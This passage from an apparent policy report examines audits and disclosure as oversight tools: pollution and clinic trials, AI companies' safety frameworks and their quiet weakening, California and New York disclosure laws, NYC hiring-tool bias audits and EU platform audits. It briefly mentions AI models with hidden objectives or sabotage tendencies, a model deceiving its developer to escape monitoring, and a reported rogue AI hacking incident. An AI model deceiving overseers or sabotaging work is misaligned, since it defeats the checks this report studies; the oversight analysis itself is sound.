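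Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
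- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. When engineers took their own readings, 59% were above the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

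The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This supports the theory that auditors are lenient partly because clients choose and pay them.

Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

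The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants risked the heaviest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the plant's electricity cut off more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under 1.5 times the limit.

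The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because without backchecks auditors could have kept the extra money and continued as before. Random assignment alone might also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit. The effect of the whole package might fade if auditors began colluding with the people checking them, which a two-year trial could easily miss.

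The research funder 3ie reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules in response to the trial so that audits would be independent.

### Clinics in Uganda

Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, tested whether patients could do some of the monitoring themselves. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, the trial covered 50 rural clinics. Local organisations held two rounds of village meetings to involve residents in running their clinic and help them hold its staff to account. Residents received information about the clinic's performance, which in programmes of this kind can include how often staff are absent or medicines run out.

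A year later, residents were monitoring their clinics more closely and health workers seemed to be working harder. Infant weight, immunisation and child survival had improved considerably. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* that the gains lasted with little further help. They also tested a cheaper programme that encouraged participation without telling residents how the staff were performing. It had no effect on the quality of care or on health, so meetings alone were apparently not enough, as Arnstein had seen in Providence.

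*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) describes a larger trial based on the 2009 one. Its main comparison covers 187 clinics and 7,288 households. Organisers gave residents and staff a report card comparing their clinic with the district average. The two groups discussed it separately, then met to agree on what each would do. The organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

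After 20 months, the quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction had each improved by less than 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. Raffler and colleagues found no improvement in child mortality or other health outcomes and no increase in clinic use. Residents also didn't monitor or pressure staff more than before. The slightly better care probably came from staff responding directly to the report cards and meetings.

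The results may differ because health in Uganda had improved in the ten years between the trials, leaving less room for a programme like this to help. In the later trial, child mortality did fall in the poorest areas with the highest initial death rates. Raffler and colleagues also compare six similar health studies, a small sample, and find that the programmes generally worked better where health was worse.

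The 2009 result may also have been partly luck. *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, a review of the later trial, argues that the 25 clinics that received the original programme were too few for a reliable test. Small trials that find a clear effect often overestimate its size.

The review also questions how the later trial measured community monitoring. The measure included attendance at village meetings and whether residents thought people would notice if a health worker didn't come to work. It didn't include complaints to district officials, so it could have missed some of the pressure that residents applied. But this gap would not explain why health didn't improve.

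### How far the results apply to AI

Researchers could measure gravel, wastewater and child deaths without relying on the people under scrutiny. Some AI audits can be checked almost as independently. For example, a second auditor could use the same logs to recalculate how often a hiring tool gave older applicants a low grade, and a regulator could then reward accurate auditors, as in the Gujarat trial.

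Paying auditors to agree would work less well for detecting a hidden objective or a tendency to sabotage, because it could reward them for sharing a blind spot. Olken's test roads served a similar purpose to planted faults in AI models, but his team could build test roads much like the real ones.

AI audits may also be backed by weaker enforcement. In Gujarat, the plants that reduced pollution most were those most likely to face severe penalties. An AI company that receives a critical audit in private and faces no penalty has little reason to change, much like a plant that was slightly over the pollution limit.

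The Indonesian trial gives more reason to think that audits can work without strong legal penalties, since prosecutions were rare there too. However, the auditors announced their findings to people who could vote the village head out. An AI audit might have a similar effect if customers read it and could easily switch to another supplier. A company could prevent this if it were able to redact the worst findings.

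Citizen monitoring is likely to be harder with AI because people can see much less. Villagers knew whether they had received their wages, and patients could tell when a nurse was absent, but rejected job applicants usually can't see even their own grades from a hiring tool. Monitoring had mixed results even when people could see the service, so similar meetings about a hiring tool would probably achieve little unless applicants had data on how it treats different groups. An audit could supply that data, although Gonzalez and colleagues' result suggests that some people might then leave the checking to the auditor.

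The Indonesian wage result suggests that people are more likely to use a right when they benefit personally. An applicant has a reason to get a missing degree added to their file. But proving that a tool discriminates against everyone over 40 takes far more work and mostly helps other people, so it may require a union, a campaign group or a class action.

These trials provide less evidence about participation with real decision-making power. The researchers mostly added information and consultation, which are on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder. The Indonesian village meetings had to approve the accounts before more money arrived, but this was true in every village in the trial, so the trial did not test the effect of that power. The weak average results are therefore not good evidence against giving a works council or an applicants' panel a veto over a hiring tool.

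Companies may also shift problems to places where auditors don't look, as some Indonesian officials may have done by hiring relatives. A frontier developer whose auditors examine only its public model could take more risks with models it uses internally.

A trial like the one in Gujarat would be more practical for hiring tools than for frontier AI, because thousands of employers use hiring tools. A regulator could randomly assign independent auditors to half of a large group of employers, recheck some of the audits, and later compare how the tools in each half graded equally qualified older and younger applicants. The trial could show whether audits change how employers choose and configure their tools, but it would show much less about how a frontier developer would respond.

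## What AI companies disclose and whether disclosure changes their conduct

There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial like the ones in Indonesia and Gujarat, so researchers mostly study what the companies publish. They can fairly easily see whether companies disclose more than they used to, but it is much harder to tell whether companies build or release AI differently as a result, because most of the evidence stays inside the company.

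### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build large general-purpose AI models on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition. The index has 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information a company could publish, such as how much hardware it used to train its main model. A company gets a point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers also discuss the scores with the companies, which can raise them by publishing more.

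| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports they submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that a public ranking can get companies to publish more. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators, and every company that was scored in both years released at least some. Part of this information was easy to disclose, such as several companies' clarification that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

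The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* added indicators that year and made several others stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. xAI and Midjourney also entered the index with 14 points each, and without them the average would have been about 46. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but Mistral had written its own report in 2024 and didn't in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher.

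Some companies did become more secretive, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions associated with its model, but it later stopped disclosing them. This is clearer evidence of declining transparency than the average score.

Companies reveal least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, which makes the published test results harder to trust.

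### Promises to the White House

An index of disclosures can't show whether companies do what they say. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer by checking promises that 16 companies had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. The researchers split eight broad commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%.

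Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of such protection. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

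High scores are also ambiguous, because a company that attacks its own models to find weaknesses may have been doing so before it signed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments or their effects.

### Safety frameworks and their wording

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published. Six other companies had not kept the promise. The paper used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

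Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion would have reached 51%, so most could have improved a lot by borrowing from competitors.

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. All of them worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third. They disclose this, and they publish the reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

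Stelling and colleagues' most important finding for oversight is that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If one company writes that it will not release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and another writes that it may consider delaying one, only the first would break its promise by releasing such a model. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

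Companies can break even firmly worded commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, yet released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of the framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out.

### How companies revise their promises

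Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced each commitment in these frameworks from one version to the next. For eight revisions, the company also published an account of its changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu counted 392 changes in these eight revisions that affected what the companies had promised. The companies' accounts didn't mention 30% of these changes even in general terms. For another 34%, they mentioned the subject but not what had changed or in which direction.

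Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of the threshold referred only to "historical rates", with no number. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Across the 12 revisions that Zhu traced, about 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework's binding text. When the 173 commitments that companies added are included, that share falls to just under half of all changes. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, failing to identify 70% of weakenings in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

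Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, and no second person coded them independently. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Other Claude models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They matched much more often on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%.

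Anyone could find these changes by comparing the two texts. But an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will miss any promise the company has dropped.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

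The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these larger developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send, normally every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

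New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of framework and very similar reports on new models. The table shows the main differences, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
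| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Registration | No | A disclosure statement every two years |

New York may develop its rules further, since its new office can write regulations (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

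California's SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow range of incidents, and a biased hiring tool falls far outside it. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

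Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, which apply when a company makes false statements, fails to file required reports or breaks its own framework. Penalizing a company for breaking its framework gives voluntary promises legal force for the first time, but it also encourages vague wording, because a company can't easily violate a promise to consider something. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

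Companies have started to comply with California's AI safety law. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out its plans, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the law, so its compliance is little evidence of how reluctant companies will act. By July 2026 its compliance framework had gone through four versions. A changelog lists the changes, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so Zhu could not check the changelog against them.

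The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalties in the law's first 11 months. This might mean that companies are complying, that nobody has detected violations, or that investigations are still under way. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised annual summary isn't due until January 2027. New York's act has not yet taken effect.

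### More publication, little evidence of different conduct

AI companies publish more about safety than they did in 2023. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached, which suggests that the laws helped prompt these changes. But the index found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

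There is little evidence that disclosure changes how companies behave. After the first edition of the transparency index, some companies set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. These procedures changed how the companies handle reporting, but they didn't necessarily make any model safer.

SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have made companies explain them more fully. The companies' accounts of their changes left out 60% of them in three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in five completed afterwards. There is also no sign yet that penalties for breaking a framework have led companies to promise less. Of the changes to existing commitments, 78% weakened them before the law and 72% did afterwards. With so few revisions, neither comparison can show what the law caused.

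Companies may have changed in ways that these studies can't detect. If a developer improved its security before describing it in a framework, Stelling and colleagues would see only the new text. Better evidence would show that a published commitment changed a decision. For example, internal records might show that managers delayed a planned release because the model crossed a threshold in their framework. Readers of the company's website can't see such records, but a regulator or an embedded evaluator could look for them.

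### Who can use the information

Business customers are among those best placed to act on what AI companies disclose. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask detailed questions before signing a contract. Five large members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI and Google, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, public pressure may stop working once a company looks about as open as its competitors.

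Employees can also compare a company's published promises with what they see at work. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a violation or a serious danger, but its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who learns that managers ignored a safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

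Published statements can also become evidence in an investigation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a company could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead because their reports create a written record that regulators can use later. This argument is not fully convincing, because a false claim about a model that only employees can use might never be discovered, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside check.

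Some supporters of disclosure laws see them as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem these laws are meant to solve: governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, SB 53 could be worthwhile even if it doesn't directly change companies' conduct, provided legislators use what they learn from it.

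Whether disclosure changes companies' conduct depends on asking for the right information. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that many disclosure rules don't require the information needed to meet their stated goals. California's training data law, AB 2013, requires developers to say whether their datasets include personal information. A "yes" wouldn't tell someone whether a company used their own medical records. To find out, they would need a way to search the dataset.

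Outsiders also can't easily check such statements by querying the model. It may have memorised a document without repeating it, and its answers can't show whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints from consumers, data workers or suppliers may be needed to expose false statements.

More disclosure can make it harder for people without expertise to find what matters. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider's finding that most people can neither understand nor use the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. Safety frameworks are especially hard to use because readers have to notice what is missing as well as understand what is there. Specialists can do this for the public, as Stelling and colleagues did, but they needed more than 100,000 words of explanations and suggestions to score 12 companies.

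Some information would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help thieves, and the questions used to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by having companies send their summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need to know. The public must then rely on the office to read the summaries critically and notice what the company left out. The law requires the office to review incident reports, but not these summaries.

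## What happened when laws required independent audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on what AI developers report about themselves. A few other laws require companies to hire an independent auditor. New York City has required independent audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits in 2024. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

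### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

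Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule of thumb or any other pass mark. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.30 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break other laws against discrimination. The ratio also doesn't show sampling error. With only 100 people in each group, the 12-point gap in the example has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance.

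The audits don't have to cover age or disability, so an audit that complied with the law could have missed the age bias alleged in *Mobley*.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

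These numbers don't show that any particular employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgment, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. In practice, each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or uses one and considers it exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

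An early draft of the city's rules would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA (2024). The society also quotes the co-founder of an auditing firm, who said many employers argue that their tool is exempt because it doesn't entirely replace human decisions. Those employers misread the rules, which can cover a tool even when a person makes the final choice.

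The study began less than four months after the law took effect, and its sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it mostly covers professional jobs. But Gerchick and colleagues, who searched until November 2024, also found few audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

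One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. This is one of the few documented cases of the law changing what an employer did. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and there is no requirement to audit them.

### What the published audits leave out

Wright and colleagues found audits containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.80. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers with bad results also had reason to hide them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer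 took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups and didn't reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it.

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits, published in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier result because an audit often contains dozens of ratios, so many audits can have a low one even if low ratios are rare overall.

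A bigger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 36 out of 150, or 24%, and their ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.43. In general, if x applicants are missing, a group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

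selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

where "selected" and "applied" count only the people known to belong to the group. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check this way might really have been below 0.80. They accept that missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

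Some audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases the auditor generated the scores at random. Random scores treat all groups about equally, so such an audit would make any tool look fair. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

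Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly by responding to complaints. According to Hoodline (2026), it received only two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, the period that the New York State Comptroller later audited.

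Violations may be more common than the small number of complaints suggests. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the helpline worked perfectly, an applicant would struggle to know that an employer had used an unaudited tool.

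The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's reviewers checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department might have resolved these in the employers' favour after investigating, but the difference is large enough to suggest that its checks were weak. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

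All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The department was therefore checking some of the most visibly compliant employers, and it couldn't learn from the review how many others should have published an audit but hadn't.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The department promised to handle complaints better, check audits more closely, and include demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and said there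 was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the department had barely looked for such evidence.

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A May 2026 City Council bill would create an office for complaints about unlawful uses of AI. These changes make enforcement more likely, but employers paying penalties or correcting faulty audits would be better evidence of it.

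Connecticut's SB5, which will apply to hiring tools from October 2027, requires notices instead of audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). It also lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test their tools and keep the results, whereas Local Law 144 gives them a reason to hide bad results. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

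### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, which use AI to rank posts, target advertisements and find banned content. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with their duties under the Act. Each platform then publishes the auditor's report and an implementation report responding to the auditor's recommendations.

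Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The reports seemed critical at first sight. All of the first 19 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions (Gjorgjiev, 2026), and in the second round 19 of 23 services received negative opinions.

The results for individual duties were much better. KPMG (2026) counts 72% of conclusions as positive in the first round, 17% as positive with comments and 11% as negative. In the second round, the figures were 79%, 15% and 6%. A service can do well on most duties and still get a negative report for failing one or two.

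Negative conclusions may have fallen because platforms fixed some of the problems their auditors had found. But the percentages in each round add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor declined to give an opinion. If an auditor finds a violation one year and declines to judge it the next, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four new services. KPMG, which sells these audits, acknowledges that European Commission investigations continued to limit the auditors' overall conclusions.

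#### When auditors declined to judge

In the first round of audits under the DSA, auditors declined to judge whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. The Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, was already investigating all four. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen.

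This concern is reasonable, but auditors often work with incomplete evidence, and they can still report what they saw. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. As a result, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a violation. The Commission's rules call for a "clear opinion", according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

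Where auditors did give opinions on systemic risk, they mostly checked procedures. The DSA requires a platform to assess systemic risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They didn't say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment, which would have required deciding what counts as critical. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in any depth, particularly the risks of recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see.

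#### The auditor that X replaced

By contrast, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but didn't produce the assessment. One of X's policies leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a way of reducing risk, because FTI thought it might also create risk.

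X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. For the second round of audits, it hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The auditor that was harshest on systemic risk lost X as a client, which fits the theory that auditors who depend on their clients for business have a reason to be lenient. But X may have had reasons that it didn't publish. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it.

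On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The fine is weak evidence that the audits led to penalties, because the Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, and it bases its decisions on its own legal findings. When it imposed the fine, it was still investigating X's handling of systemic risk, so FTI's most critical findings had not yet led to a change at X or a penalty.

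### Illinois and the missing profession

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, extends mandatory audits to frontier AI. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers must also publish a safety framework, update it annually, and report on new models before releasing them.

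The audits will cover developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law requires an independent third-party auditor and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the audit results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped word the bill. Much of what auditors check will probably come from the developer's own safety framework, which is often vaguely worded.

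In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law relies on a profession that doesn't exist. Financial auditors have qualifications, detailed standards and regulators who can discipline them. Frontier AI auditors have little of this. If a developer can't find a competent auditor, it could hire an incompetent one and still comply with the law.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that an auditing profession is unlikely to develop until someone has to pay for audits. Evidence from New York and Europe supports this. Eleven organisations produced the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues found in the law's first 16 months, and in Europe large accounting firms took on most of the work straight away. Illinois has also allowed almost a year and a half between signing its law and requiring audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the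 largest developers could easily afford a basic audit.

The argument that a mandate would create auditors is convincing about their number but much less so about their quality. Some auditors in New York satisfied the law with simple arithmetic on poor data. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified, but they reported much more honestly only when a trial changed who chose, paid and checked them. A mandate for frontier AI could likewise produce many auditors who are good at writing acceptable reports, unless someone checks whether the reports are accurate.

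Other states are trying to develop the auditing profession more directly. Transparency Coalition reports that California lawmakers passed two measures in 2026. SB 813 would have working groups set standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 would create a public registry and forbid unregistered auditors from auditing AI. Virginia's HB 797 asks a state commission to recommend how to license auditors. A registry would let states exclude bad auditors, but strict entry rules could keep out small research groups, which may have some of the best technical skills.

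### Which design choices mattered

New York's law and the DSA differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show the exact effect of any one difference. It does suggest where each law was strong or weak.

| Design choice | Local Law 144 | DSA, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whom the law covers | In practice, each employer | The European Commission, which names the services |
| Criteria | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | All the service's duties under the Act, some of them very open-ended |
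| Auditor's access | Largely undefined | A legal right to relevant data and premises |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The audit report and the service's response to it |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

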